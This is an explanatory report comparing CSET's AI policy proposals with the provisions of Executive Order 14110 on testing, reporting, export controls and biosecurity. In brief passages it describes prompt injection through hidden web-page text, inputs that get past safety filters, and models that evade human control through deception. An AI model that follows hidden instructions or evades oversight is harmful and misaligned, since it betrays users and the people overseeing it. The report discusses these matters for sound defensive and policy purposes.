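# Georgetown CSET and the White House's 2023 request for comment on national AI priorities

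## The 2023 request, the order that followed, and what CSET is known to have filed

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what a national strategy for artificial intelligence should contain. On October 30, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which gave federal agencies many AI tasks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, was advising Congress and federal agencies on the same subjects during those months. No CSET reply to OSTP's request has been found, so any comparison between what CSET wanted from the government and the order has to rely on CSET's other documents from 2022 and 2023.

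A request for information is a notice in which a government body puts questions to the public, usually before it has settled on a policy. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2023), a think tank that answered the 2023 request, describes such requests as a way for civil society and industry to give feedback to government. When an agency proposes a federal regulation, it must consider the comments it receives before issuing the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). A request for information carries less legal weight and commits the agency to very little, though OSTP did promise to consider each comment.

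OSTP published its *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Federal Register on May 26. It contains 28 questions under five headings and a 29th for any other comments. The headings cover rights, safety and national security (eight questions); equity and civil rights (five); democracy (three); the economy and jobs (seven); and public services (five). The questions closest to CSET's work are about which forms of voluntary or mandatory oversight would reduce risk, how to mitigate AI's national security risks, and how to strengthen the AI workforce. Each organisation could send one response of up to ten pages, excluding the cover page and references, by 5 p.m. on July 7. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, counted 491 comments. TechTarget reported that they ranged from calls for a central oversight agency to calls for leaving trustworthy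 AI largely to business.

OSTP requested comments to inform a National AI Strategy. The request mentions earlier executive orders among the steps already taken but no plan for a new one, so even if CSET replied, its advice would have been on the strategy rather than the executive order Biden signed.

CSET was founded in 2019 and is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes its purpose as providing decision-makers with data-driven analysis of the security implications of emerging technologies. Its main funder has been Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that also supports research on risks from advanced AI. In July 2023 its executive director, Dewey Murdick, told an advisory board of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance, that CSET had more than 60 staff. Their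 work included policy analysis, translation and data science (Murdick, 2023).

### Did CSET reply?

CSET described OSTP's questions and the deadline for replies in its June 2023 newsletter. Its newsletters normally list new publications, including written comments submitted to agencies. The July issue, sent the week after the deadline, listed no reply to OSTP. The August issue listed a comment to the National Science Foundation but none on the national strategy, and the September issue listed none on the strategy either. The October 26 issue (CSET, 2023) listed a comment to OSTP, but it answered a different request.

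CSET's web page "Summer of AI Action" also suggests that CSET did not reply to the request. It lists the White House's AI announcements from May to August 2023, with related CSET work under each. The May 23 entry covers OSTP's request and an updated federal plan for AI research, which came out together. The only CSET work listed there is a filing from March 2022, although a July 2023 reply to the request would have belonged there too.

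Other think tanks published their replies to the request. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) posted *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, by Fist, Depp and Withers (2023). The Centre for the Governance of AI posted *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues. Fist also wrote with CSET researchers that year about access to computing power and regulating the most advanced AI, but the CNAS reply is not a CSET document. Searches for the docket number, OSTP-TECH-2023-0007, return replies from other organisations but none from CSET.

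CSET probably did not reply. This conclusion is based on CSET's own announcements and on web searches rather than on the docket's full list of comments, so CSET may have filed something without announcing it.

CSET might also have stayed out because it had already answered a related request. OSTP noted that its questions covered some topics, including research and development, less completely because other recent requests had dealt with them. It named five such requests and said it would consider earlier responses to them for the national strategy. One of the five was the request behind CSET's March 2022 filing, so OSTP did have a formal contribution from CSET to consider in 2023, although it was more than a year old and about research policy.

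### What CSET put on record before the order

In date order, the main documents are these:

- March 3, 2022: CSET's *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a filing with 15 recommendations for the update of the federal AI research plan. CSET addressed it to OSTP and four other federal bodies that coordinate AI research. The first recommendation urges caution about long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI, and CSET advised the government not to commit the plan to that goal.
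- September 29, 2022: a comment to NIST on its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST released in January 2023. CSET gives the date in its summer overview.
- June 22, 2023: Murdick (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, to the House science committee. Murdick sorted the possible actions for Congress under three aims: faster innovation, limits on misuse of AI by authoritarian governments, and safety for users.
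- July 27, 2023: a comment to the National Science Foundation on a roadmap for its technology and partnerships directorate. CSET (2023) filed it twenty days after OSTP's deadline, under the name of its director of data science and research, Catherine Aiken.
- September 19, 2023: Murdick's testimony to a Senate homeland security subcommittee, at the hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Murdick supported outside auditing and red-teaming (testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm). He also wanted the government to take stock of its existing legal powers before adding new ones, and left open whether it might eventually need a new agency.

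The three filings went to the executive branch, which later wrote the order, but two of them are about research funding. The testimonies went to Congress and cover a much wider range of topics.

The closest match to the order in date and form is a blog post that grew out of the September hearing. Members of the subcommittee had asked for an actionable plan, and CSET introduced the post as an attempt to supply one, drawing on its research and "our best guesses about what is needed". The post is almost certainly "Steering Through Uncertain Waters", by Murdick and Tessa Baker, which CSET listed in its October 26 newsletter. The post mentions a remark Senator James Lankford made at the hearing, and the official record lists him as present on September 19. It therefore appeared after the hearing and at least four days before the order.

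The post made eight numbered recommendations, on reporting harm from AI, monitoring new technologies, agencies' legal authorities, software liability and testing, and federal hiring. It addressed them to Congress, as steps that Congress "should encourage government to take" now or soon, though they read like instructions to agencies. Much of the work would fall to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), NIST and the government's personnel office. Murdick and Baker argued that the government could begin under its existing powers, with some additions. Because an executive order also works through existing powers, the post is the fairest single basis for judging how close Biden's order came to CSET's agenda.

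The post is poor evidence that CSET influenced the order. It came out less than six weeks before the signing, and CSET had told readers in August that the White House was already drafting an order. By October 26, CSET had relayed a press report that the White House planned to release the order before the following week's AI summit in Britain.

CSET also filed comments after the order. On December 5, it sent OMB a comment on draft guidance for agencies, which CSET says covered appointing chief AI officers and managing AI risks (CSET, 2023). *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence* covers tasks that the order gave to NIST. CSET wrote both in response to the order, so they cannot serve as tests of it.

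### The order, and what a match with it can show

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It has legal force only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president the power to issue it, it cannot amend a statute, and a later president can cancel it. Biden's order consisted largely of tasks for particular agencies. *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents* (2024), a case study of the order, lists many of them by section and responsible official, including a national security memorandum on AI and guidance to states on automated systems in public benefits. The White House summary, quoted that week in the Pandora Report (2023), a biodefence newsletter, begins with standards for AI safety and security, then covers privacy, civil rights, workers and competition. President Trump revoked the order on January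 20, 2025, the first day of the new term. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The comparison with CSET's proposals uses three grades:

- Ordered: the text of the order contains an instruction to do substantially what CSET proposed.
- Partly ordered: Biden took up the same problem with something narrower or weaker, such as a study where CSET wanted a programme, or a requirement for federal agencies where CSET wanted one for companies.
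- Absent: the text contains nothing of the kind.

The grades apply to the order as Biden signed it, not to what agencies did later. A grade of "absent" does not mean the White House considered and rejected the idea. Only Congress could have enacted some of CSET's proposals, including reform of liability law.

"Ordered" also does not mean that CSET was the cause, because many organisations were asking for similar things at the same time. According to MeriTalk, Google used its reply to OSTP mainly to press for a stronger federal AI workforce, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wanted NIST at the forefront of technical standards. IBM wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields. CSET was also proposing changes to federal hiring, a role for NIST in testing standards and better use of existing authorities. A passage in the order that matches CSET's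 position on one of these subjects may also match a technology company's.

Research on public comments gives further grounds for caution. Tran and colleagues, who studied 2,664 comments on federal AI proposals and requests, cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule matching one group's preferences does not establish that the group captured the regulator. They also report that large computational studies find, at best, weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, however, found that agencies do respond to comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. But that work concerns formal rules, for which agencies have to build a public record of the comments they considered. Drafting an executive order leaves no comparable record, so it is even harder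 to trace a clause back to a proposal.

A citation is better evidence of influence than a resemblance, because it at least suggests that the drafters knew of the work. The federal AI research plan of May 2023 reportedly cites CSET's work on prize competitions, in which the government offers a reward for solving a set problem. *Federal Prize Competitions*, a CSET report from November 2021, is the likely source. However, CSET's "Summer of AI Action" page connected that report with a cybersecurity contest run by the defence research agency DARPA, and did not mention a citation in the research plan. The citation is a promising lead, but someone still needs to check the plan's references to confirm it.

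Even a confirmed citation would not show how large the effect was. Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues summarise, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject. The research plan's drafters had less need to cite work they disagreed with, so a citation there would probably be stronger evidence of influence. That influence would still be on the plan, which OSTP put out for rewriting in April 2025, and not on the order.

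## AI safety and testing: what CSET proposed and what the order required

Biden's order matched CSET's proposal on testing standards more closely than its other safety proposals. It did much less to create a federal system for reporting harm from AI or to make careless developers legally liable. CSET's autumn 2023 recommendations do not include the order's best-known safety requirement, that companies report on the largest models they train.

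### Caution about general-purpose AI

The federal AI research plan that OSTP was updating in 2022 called for research into "general purpose" and "human-like" AI. In its March 2022 filing, CSET pointed to other goals in the plan, such as specifying an AI system's objectives properly and keeping its behaviour in line with its designers' intentions. It wanted the government to treat these goals as strong prerequisites for any project with a realistic chance of producing a highly general, human-like system. CSET accepted that such systems were probably decades away, but worried that they might not serve humanity's interests or that nobody would be able to use them reliably.

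CSET also asked OSTP to rethink the plan's division between "narrow" and "general purpose" AI. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write about almost anything, already fell between the two because they were far from human-level but had no single application.

That second point fits the order well, because the order's main safety category covers models that work "across a wide range of contexts". The advice about research goals does not appear in the order's safety provisions. Sections 4.1 to 4.4 deal with powerful general models through testing, reporting and security, and contain no instruction for agencies to hold back from building them.

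By autumn 2023, aligning AI with human values had also dropped out of CSET's own short-term agenda. CSET's blog post after the Senate hearing left that question to researchers and did not repeat the warning in its earlier filing. The two positions are compatible, since the filing was about which research the government should fund and the post was about oversight.

### Testing standards and section 4.1

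CSET wrote in 2022 that AI systems often fail because developers test them in clean laboratory conditions and make assumptions about who will use them. It recommended testing systems where people would actually use them, with measures that matter in that setting. For an AI system that helps with maintenance, repair times are a better measure than the accuracy of its predictions. CSET also warned against relying on average scores, because typical cases dominate them and can hide the unusual conditions in which a system fails, which operators can avoid if they know about them.

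By some estimates, less than 1 percent of AI research dealt with security, and much of that assumed an attacker with full access to the model. CSET wanted more research on attacks that real adversaries could carry out, and a shared scale, like the one used in cybersecurity, for rating vulnerabilities.

In 2023 the focus of CSET's proposals moved from research to common standards. Murdick told the House science committee that software, unlike food, drugs or financial products, often goes on sale without thorough testing. He described a spectrum from current software practice to clinical trials, with the United States at one extreme. CSET added in a post that leading technology companies had their own red teams but probably each tested to a different standard. It wanted Congress to direct NIST to convene companies, civil society groups and agencies to write minimum standards for high-risk systems,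 such as those used in healthcare, hiring and law enforcement. Companies that fell short might face penalties, or those that certified compliance might get some protection from lawsuits.

Section 4.1 gave NIST a large part of this job. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to do the following:

- write companion guides on generative AI for its existing frameworks on AI risk and secure software;
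- start an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do;
- set out procedures for developers to red-team their models, especially the most powerful ones;
- help make testing environments available, working with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

The Department of Energy had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats.

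Red-teaming standards get the grade "ordered", and third-party auditing gets "partly ordered". NIST's guidance had to cover auditing, but the red-teaming procedures were meant to help developers test their own models, and section 4.1 neither required an outside audit nor set a penalty for failing one. CSET's 2022 proposals for research on testing and reliability also get "partly ordered", because the order's benchmarks were to focus on capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, rather than on whether an ordinary hospital or maintenance system works in the conditions where staff use it.

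The order also left open what red-teaming involves. It defined the practice as structured testing to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) calls red-teaming at this level of description "strikingly vague". According to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, participants at a CSET workshop acknowledged that there were no best practices. The criticism about vagueness is fair, although the order did give NIST the task of supplying the missing detail.

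When NIST asked for public advice on that task, CSET (2024) replied in February that red-teamers should attack the larger system around a model, as well as typing prompts into the model and checking the answers. For instance, a model might leak sensitive data it can access, or a user might find an input that gets past a safety filter. CSET said these risks were less well understood than the flaws of models on their own.

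CSET also wanted foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) and safety-critical systems to undergo three kinds of testing, with increasing independence from the company. In the first, the company's employees design and run the test. In the second, they design it and outside experts carry it out. In the third, an independent organisation controls the whole exercise. CSET recommended a separate study of how to use accreditation bodies, which vet the organisations that certify products, because a body that is weak or has conflicts of interest could approve poor testing.

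### Section 4.2 and the 10^26 threshold

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports to the government from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register text defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against misuse still meets the definition.

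Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), and the results of red-team tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. These provisions did not let the government block a model because of what a company reported.

Until the Secretary set more detailed criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single calculation such as a multiplication. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 x 10^14 operations per second:

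- Together they perform 10,000 x 4 x 10^14 = 4 x 10^18 operations per second.
- Reaching 10^26 takes 10^26 / (4 x 10^18) = 2.5 x 10^7 seconds.
- At 86,400 seconds a day, that is about 290 days.

It would take 29 days with 100,000 such chips. A much lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 10,000 chips would pass that threshold in about seven hours.

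The order also required owners to report large computing clusters, defined as closely connected machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. If each chip in the example had a theoretical maximum of 10^15, the cluster's maximum would be 10^19, a tenth of the threshold. The company would have to report a model that passed 10^26 operations, but not the cluster used to train it.

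Such a threshold is easy to apply because a company knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts. But better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given dangerous capability, as Fist and colleagues pointed out in their reply to OSTP for the Center for a New American Security. A fixed threshold therefore misses more over time. The order addressed this by requiring the Secretary to update the criteria regularly.

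### A common system for reporting harm

Reports under section 4.2 describe a model and how its developer built, tested and protected it. CSET was more concerned with finding out what went wrong after people started using AI, but the available data were poor. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) observed that two public databases showed a steep rise in incidents but that their totals differed substantially, probably because they defined and collected incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, which CSET used for its own research, contained more than 540 incidents by June 2023. It relied mainly on English-language news, so it probably missed many incidents in non-English-speaking countries and many that journalists did not find interesting.

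CSET's framework requires four things before an incident counts as AI harm: an affected person, place or thing; actual or potential harm; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link exists if the harm would not have happened had the AI been absent or behaved differently. The AI need not have malfunctioned or been the only cause.

Hoffmann and Frase apply this to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The pedestrian is the affected entity, and the death is a "harm event" because harm definitely occurred. The harm is also tangible, meaning that outsiders can observe and verify it. The car's AI model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised this one late, which directly links the AI system to the death. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not qualify, because staff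 had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check and the AI was not involved. The Arizona incident would have been a near miss if the pedestrian had jumped clear at the last second.

That autumn, CSET proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. OMB would lead a group of oversight agencies in deciding which incidents to report, what information to include, how to submit it and who would follow up. After agencies had tried the system out, Congress would make reporting mandatory for companies doing business in the United States. The requirement would cover both actual harm and near misses above some threshold of severity, scale or frequency. An AI system that jams a printer and shreds a sheet of paper was CSET's example of an incident too small to report. Existing regulators would apply the rules in their own fields, with reviews perhaps every six months at first.

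Biden's order included only parts of CSET's incident-reporting proposal. Section 4.3 set up a board to advise on, among other subjects, responding to AI incidents in critical infrastructure. A later section required the Department of Health and Human Services to develop specifications for a central repository of harm from AI in healthcare, which is close to CSET's idea but limited to one field. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a CSET paper by Dixon and Frase written after the order, still found no concerted US effort to collect incidents and learn from them. CSET's explainer on the paper said the order showed an intent to capture incident data but gave no details of how.

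In the February 2024 comment, CSET argued that the country would need several kinds of reporting. Mandatory reports are more consistent but burdensome and slow to adapt. Voluntary reports are more flexible, but companies may leave out what embarrasses them. Reports from the public can catch new kinds of harm, though their quality varies most. CSET wanted mandatory reporting for serious or novel errors, and it wanted seriousness to depend partly on how many people an error affected. Otherwise, a long-running fault that slightly harmed a very large number of people might never qualify. Its early work also suggested that severity ratings for different kinds of harm, such as financial loss and injury, were hard to compare.

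*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, there was still no consensus on what an AI "incident" is. Outside government, however, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* originally used ten types of harm taken from CSET's categories.

### Liability for skipping basic precautions

CSET also wanted a review of federal statutes, followed by reforms to make developers liable if they neglected basic practices such as security and reporting. It feared that companies could otherwise release "half-baked systems with impunity", and that reform would get harder as AI companies grew more numerous and powerful. Murdick had singled out the licence agreements that users accept when they install software, which often free the supplier from responsibility for any problem.

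The post mentioned several ideas from others, including a "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components that shows who is affected when someone finds a flaw in a shared component. CSET also suggested dividing liability between a system's developer and the organisation using it according to what caused the harm, such as a bias built into the system or use beyond its intended purpose. CSET acknowledged that the area needed more work and that it had little research of its own on the options.

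Liability reform needed Congress, but Biden could have ordered the proposed review. The order's safety provisions do not include one. The closest passage is a statement of principle in section 2 of the Federal Register text that using AI does not excuse organisations from their legal obligations and that the government will enforce existing consumer protection law.

### Were the matches distinctive?

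The replies to OSTP from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Schuett and colleagues) and the Center for a New American Security help show which of these ideas were particular to CSET.

| Proposal | CSET, 2023 | Schuett and colleagues | Fist and colleagues | Safety provisions of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and safety standards | Yes, through NIST | Yes, building on NIST's framework | Yes, building on NIST's framework | Ordered |
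| Outside testing or audits | Standards for them | Required for the most advanced models | Recommended, possibly with accreditation | Partly ordered |
| Reports on large training runs | Not in the autumn post | Required above a threshold | Licences above a threshold | Reports required |
| National reporting of AI harm | Yes | No | No, but monitoring of released models | Partly ordered, mostly in single sectors |
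| Liability reform | Review and reform | Liability useful but insufficient | Congress should consider it | Absent |

CSET's proposals matched the order most closely on testing standards. This was also the least distinctive match, since all three organisations wanted such standards and saw a role for NIST's work. The order did much less on CSET's most distinctive proposal, the national system for reporting harm.

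Section 4.2 of the order looks more like the other two replies. Schuett and colleagues asked for mandatory reports on training runs above a threshold, with a voluntary trial first. Fist and colleagues wanted a dedicated regulator to license the most advanced models, which goes well beyond reporting. They suggested a threshold of about 10^27 "bit operations", a measure from US export controls that multiplies each operation by the bit length of the numbers involved. For 16-bit numbers, this is about 6 x 10^25 operations, not far below the figure in the order. CSET's autumn post did not include such reporting, but that does not mean CSET opposed it, since its researchers worked jointly with Fist.

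### After the revocation

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the instructions in sections 4.1 and 4.2. Where agencies could not immediately undo work that conflicted with his new policy, the replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) required them to grant every available exemption until they could. The revocation did not automatically withdraw guidance that NIST had already published, but companies had never been required to follow it.

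The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST soon after Biden's order and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre continued to work with companies on voluntary testing, with an emphasis on national security risks and US competitiveness.

In March 2025, CSET repeated much of its 2023 advice in its recommendations to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan. It called for research into testing advanced systems and for federal bodies to establish authoritative benchmarks. It again recommended incident reporting, this time across federal agencies and high-risk private uses, and added protection for whistleblowers. The Action Plan, published that July, directed the government to promote the capacity to respond to AI incidents, which is narrower than a common system for reporting them.

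A later order, Executive Order 14409, created a voluntary federal review of advanced models. Companies that take part may have to answer detailed questions about how they built their models and what red-teaming found, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The review could therefore give the government some of the information that section 4.2 covered, and possibly more. But reporting under section 4.2 was compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the new review could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

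## National security: what CSET proposed and what the order required

Biden's order did not require any of CSET's main national security proposals. It addressed several of the same problems, including foreign use of American cloud computing, theft of AI models and sales of dangerous DNA, but with narrower or weaker measures. It did not include CSET's main advice on export controls, which was to coordinate them with allies and check whether they work.

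### Export controls and competition with China

The best-known US restrictions on Chinese AI are separate from the order. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules on October 17, 2023, thirteen days before Biden signed the order. BIS acted under its own export regulations, so any match between CSET's views and those rules does not count as a match with the order.

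In his June testimony, Murdick accepted slowing rivals as a policy goal but asked whether anyone knew if the chip controls were doing so. He said the controls might also discourage American companies from developing the most advanced chips. He wanted the government to monitor the effects of each control and adjust it, which it had no comprehensive way of doing. During questioning, he added that export controls work only if the United States and its allies impose them together, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript.

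Enforcement was another difficulty. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the September Senate hearing that one Chinese memory-chip company reportedly had 800 people working full time to replace American technology. By his count, the whole US export control agency had 300 staff.

Murdick also told the House committee that China "isn't 10 feet tall" and that fear of its progress should not deter oversight of AI at home. Part of his reasoning was that large language models were a low priority for China, behind surveillance and military command systems, because they might produce politically sensitive text. But Chinese companies have since become leading developers of such models.

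Coordinated export controls and regular evaluation of them are both graded "absent". CSET repeated both requests in its March 2025 advice to the Trump administration, calling for joint efforts with allies and rigorous evaluation of whether the controls remained effective.

### How to use an advanced chip without importing it

Export controls on chips leave a gap, because a developer needs the chips' computing power and does not have to own them. In 2023 a Chinese company could get that power as follows:

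1. A US cloud company buys advanced chips and installs them in a data centre in Virginia. The chips stay in the country, so there is no export.
2. The Chinese developer opens an account, pays for computing time and sends its code and training data over the internet.
3. The chips in Virginia train the model.
4. The developer downloads the finished model, or leaves it in the data centre and uses it from China.

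CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a two-part series of posts from May and June 2023, explained why the October 2022 chip controls did not stop Chinese companies from using the cloud to get around them. BIS regards cloud computing as a service, whereas its main controls apply to physical goods, software and technology. It also treats the customer, rather than the cloud company, as the exporter. A media report had already alleged that at least one Chinese company was using the cloud this way.

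That left the rules on "US persons", a category that covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, US companies, and anyone located in the United States. The government can forbid them to support certain activities abroad, even when no controlled product changes hands. But the person must know whom or what they are supporting, and a US company's separately established foreign subsidiary does not count as a US person. CSET found that the government's power depended on the customer:

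| Customer or use in China | Power over US persons involved in the sale | Position in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence, or weapons of mass destruction | Existing BIS rules | In force |
| Other military, security or intelligence services | Authority from Congress, December 2022 | No BIS rule yet |
| Anyone else | BIS "arguably" had authority | No BIS rule yet |

These rules did not apply if no US person took part in the sale. CSET's example was a French cloud company selling to a Chinese customer from a data centre in Indonesia.

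CSET recommended against restricting cloud services for all Chinese customers under the rules at the time. No other country had an equivalent of the "US persons" rules, so foreign cloud companies could avoid them by taking Americans off their China sales teams. American companies could not do that, so they would bear most of the cost. Chinese developers might also get similar total performance by buying or renting more of the weaker chips that the controls did not cover.

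CSET thought a restriction aimed at military, security and intelligence users might be more feasible, but it had doubts about that too. Allies might disagree about which companies were complicit in such work. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which promotes sharing technology between companies and the armed forces, also made it nearly impossible to be sure that a Chinese customer was purely commercial.

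Either control would depend on cloud companies finding out who their customers were and where they were located, which the law did not require. CSET therefore thought any effective control would probably need new "know your customer" rules, and promised further work on them with the Center for a New American Security.

### What the order did about cloud customers

Section 4.2(c) of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose rules for US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing power and storage. Providers would have to report and identify any foreign customer who used their service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign companies reselling the service would have to supply the same information. Section 4.2(d) required further rules, due within 180 days, to make those resellers verify their foreign customers'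 identities and keep records such as payment details and internet addresses.

The requirement to verify a US provider's direct foreign customers came from an earlier order, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office (White House, 2021). That order was also about malicious cyber activity. Biden extended the checks to resellers and added the reports on AI training.

The proposal for "know your customer" rules is graded "partly ordered". Sections 4.2(c) and (d) would have produced some of the information CSET said was missing, but their stated purpose was to stop cyberattacks, and they did not prevent anyone in China from renting chips. The order did not impose a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which was consistent with CSET's advice. It also did not include the narrower restriction on military, security and intelligence users, which is graded "absent".

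The initial threshold for reporting foreign training runs was also high. A run had to pass both the 10^26 threshold for models and the threshold for large clusters. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is below the cluster threshold, so a cloud provider would not have to report a foreign customer who used it to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. The reporting requirement would still apply to a company developing its own model of this kind there.

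CSET remained cautious after BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023, and its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* advised against controlling US companies' cloud sales to Chinese customers. CSET considered data centres run by Chinese cloud companies outside China the most worrying route, but said the new rule had already dealt with them by applying controls based on where a company is headquartered. It said that whether to go further depended partly on the scale of the problem.

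That is also a good argument for collecting the information. Baksh (2023), in *Lawmakers Hear Support for Expanding Authority to Control China’s Access to AI*, quoted Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security as saying that checks on customers whose computing use exceeds some level would help show how big the problem was. He saw the checks as a precursor to export controls on the cloud.

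### CSET's objections to the proposed rule

The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposed rule on January 29, a day after the 90-day deadline. The rule combined the customer checks from the 2021 order with the AI reports from Biden's order. In CSET's April 29 response, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) supported the checks but asked the department to delay the AI reporting requirement until allies had agreed to similar rules.

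Feldgoise and Dohmen's reason was that the reports might drive customers away. Developers in allied countries might not want an American cloud company telling the US government about their models, and could move to a provider elsewhere. The rule could not apply to foreign providers or the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. This also weakened the customer checks, since a malicious customer could go to a company that did not check its customers. Feldgoise and Dohmen still thought the checks were a worthwhile first step.

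Feldgoise and Dohmen also thought the department had not explained why it wanted to monitor the training of models rather than their use. Hackers can download free models instead of training their own, as criminals had recently done with Meta's Llama 2. The two suggested that looking for harmful uses of models on cloud services might be more precise, if technically feasible.

Deciding which models to report would also be difficult. Most recent language models can write computer code, so a broad reading of "potential capabilities" for cyberattacks would cover nearly all of them. A model might also become dangerous only late in its development, or its capabilities might become apparent only after release. Feldgoise and Dohmen considered a computing threshold the best available test of size, but an imperfect one. For example, a developer could split a training run of 1.5 x 10^26 operations between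 two cloud companies, and each would see only 7.5 x 10^25.

CSET supported the part of the rule that came mainly from Trump's 2021 order but wanted to delay the AI-specific part, which came from Biden's. Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order was therefore not a simple success for CSET.

Searches found neither a final version of the rule nor a notice withdrawing it. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the AI reports, but he did not cancel the separate 2021 order that called for the customer checks.

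The gap in the export controls was still open in 2026. In May, Tan (2026) argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that US policymakers will eventually have to restrict cloud access in some way if they keep restricting China's access to the most advanced AI. A Senate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clear authority to restrict that access. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports that aim but says the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

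### Stolen and copied models

A rival who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training it. In July 2023, John Bansemer pointed out in a CSET post, *Securing AI Makes for Safer AI*, that anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run an exact copy or train the model further. He wanted developers to build in security early, because the history of the internet had shown that adding it later is hard and expensive.

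Even if the weights are protected, an attacker can put questions to a model, record the answers and use them to train another model, a method called distillation. The copy is inexact but can be very capable. Developers can limit or monitor how many answers each user receives, although Bansemer warned that distillation needs relatively few answers.

He also described attacks that make a model fail, such as altering a stop sign so that an image classifier reads it as a speed limit sign. Limiting users' queries and withholding details such as the model's confidence in its answer make these attacks harder. A language model connected to other software may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, in text the same colour as the background. Other programs should therefore treat a model's output as untrusted.

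Model security is rated "partly ordered" because the company reports under section 4.2(a) covered security measures and NIST's guidance under section 4.1 covered secure development. Neither section set a minimum level of security or mentioned distillation. At the September hearing, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had gone further and asked for a legal requirement that developers of powerful AI maintain adequate security during and after training.

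### DNA screening and biological weapons

Murdick and Alstott disagreed at that hearing about how much chatbots add to the risk of biological attacks. Murdick thought recent coverage might exaggerate the danger, since scientific protocols were already online and beginners could learn laboratory techniques from videos or buy kits for modifying bacteria. He considered chatbots "at this stage" convenient for an attacker but not decisive. Alstott said existing AI could already assist with such attacks. He thought expert information had been one of the last barriers, because a pandemic pathogen, unlike a nuclear bomb, needs no rare material and multiplies in human cells.

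CSET and the order agreed on one remedy, which was to screen requests for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order did not have to check whether a customer was asking for a dangerous sequence, because the federal guidance from 2010 was voluntary. Murdick wanted to make screening mandatory for all of them. Screening would help whether an attacker's instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook.

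Section 4.4 of the order took a less direct approach, giving OSTP 180 days, until late April 2024, to create a framework encouraging DNA suppliers to screen purchases. Within another 180 days, agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security also had to develop ways to stress-test the screening.

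Mandatory DNA screening is therefore rated "partly ordered". The funding condition would give suppliers a strong commercial reason to screen, but a supplier could still ignore the framework and sell to customers without federal grants, for whom screening may matter most. Screening also has a technical limit. Allen told the senators that biosecurity rules rely mainly on lists of known pathogens, while AI could help design new ones that aren't listed. The order partly addressed this problem by requiring OSTP to set up ways to keep identifying dangerous sequences.

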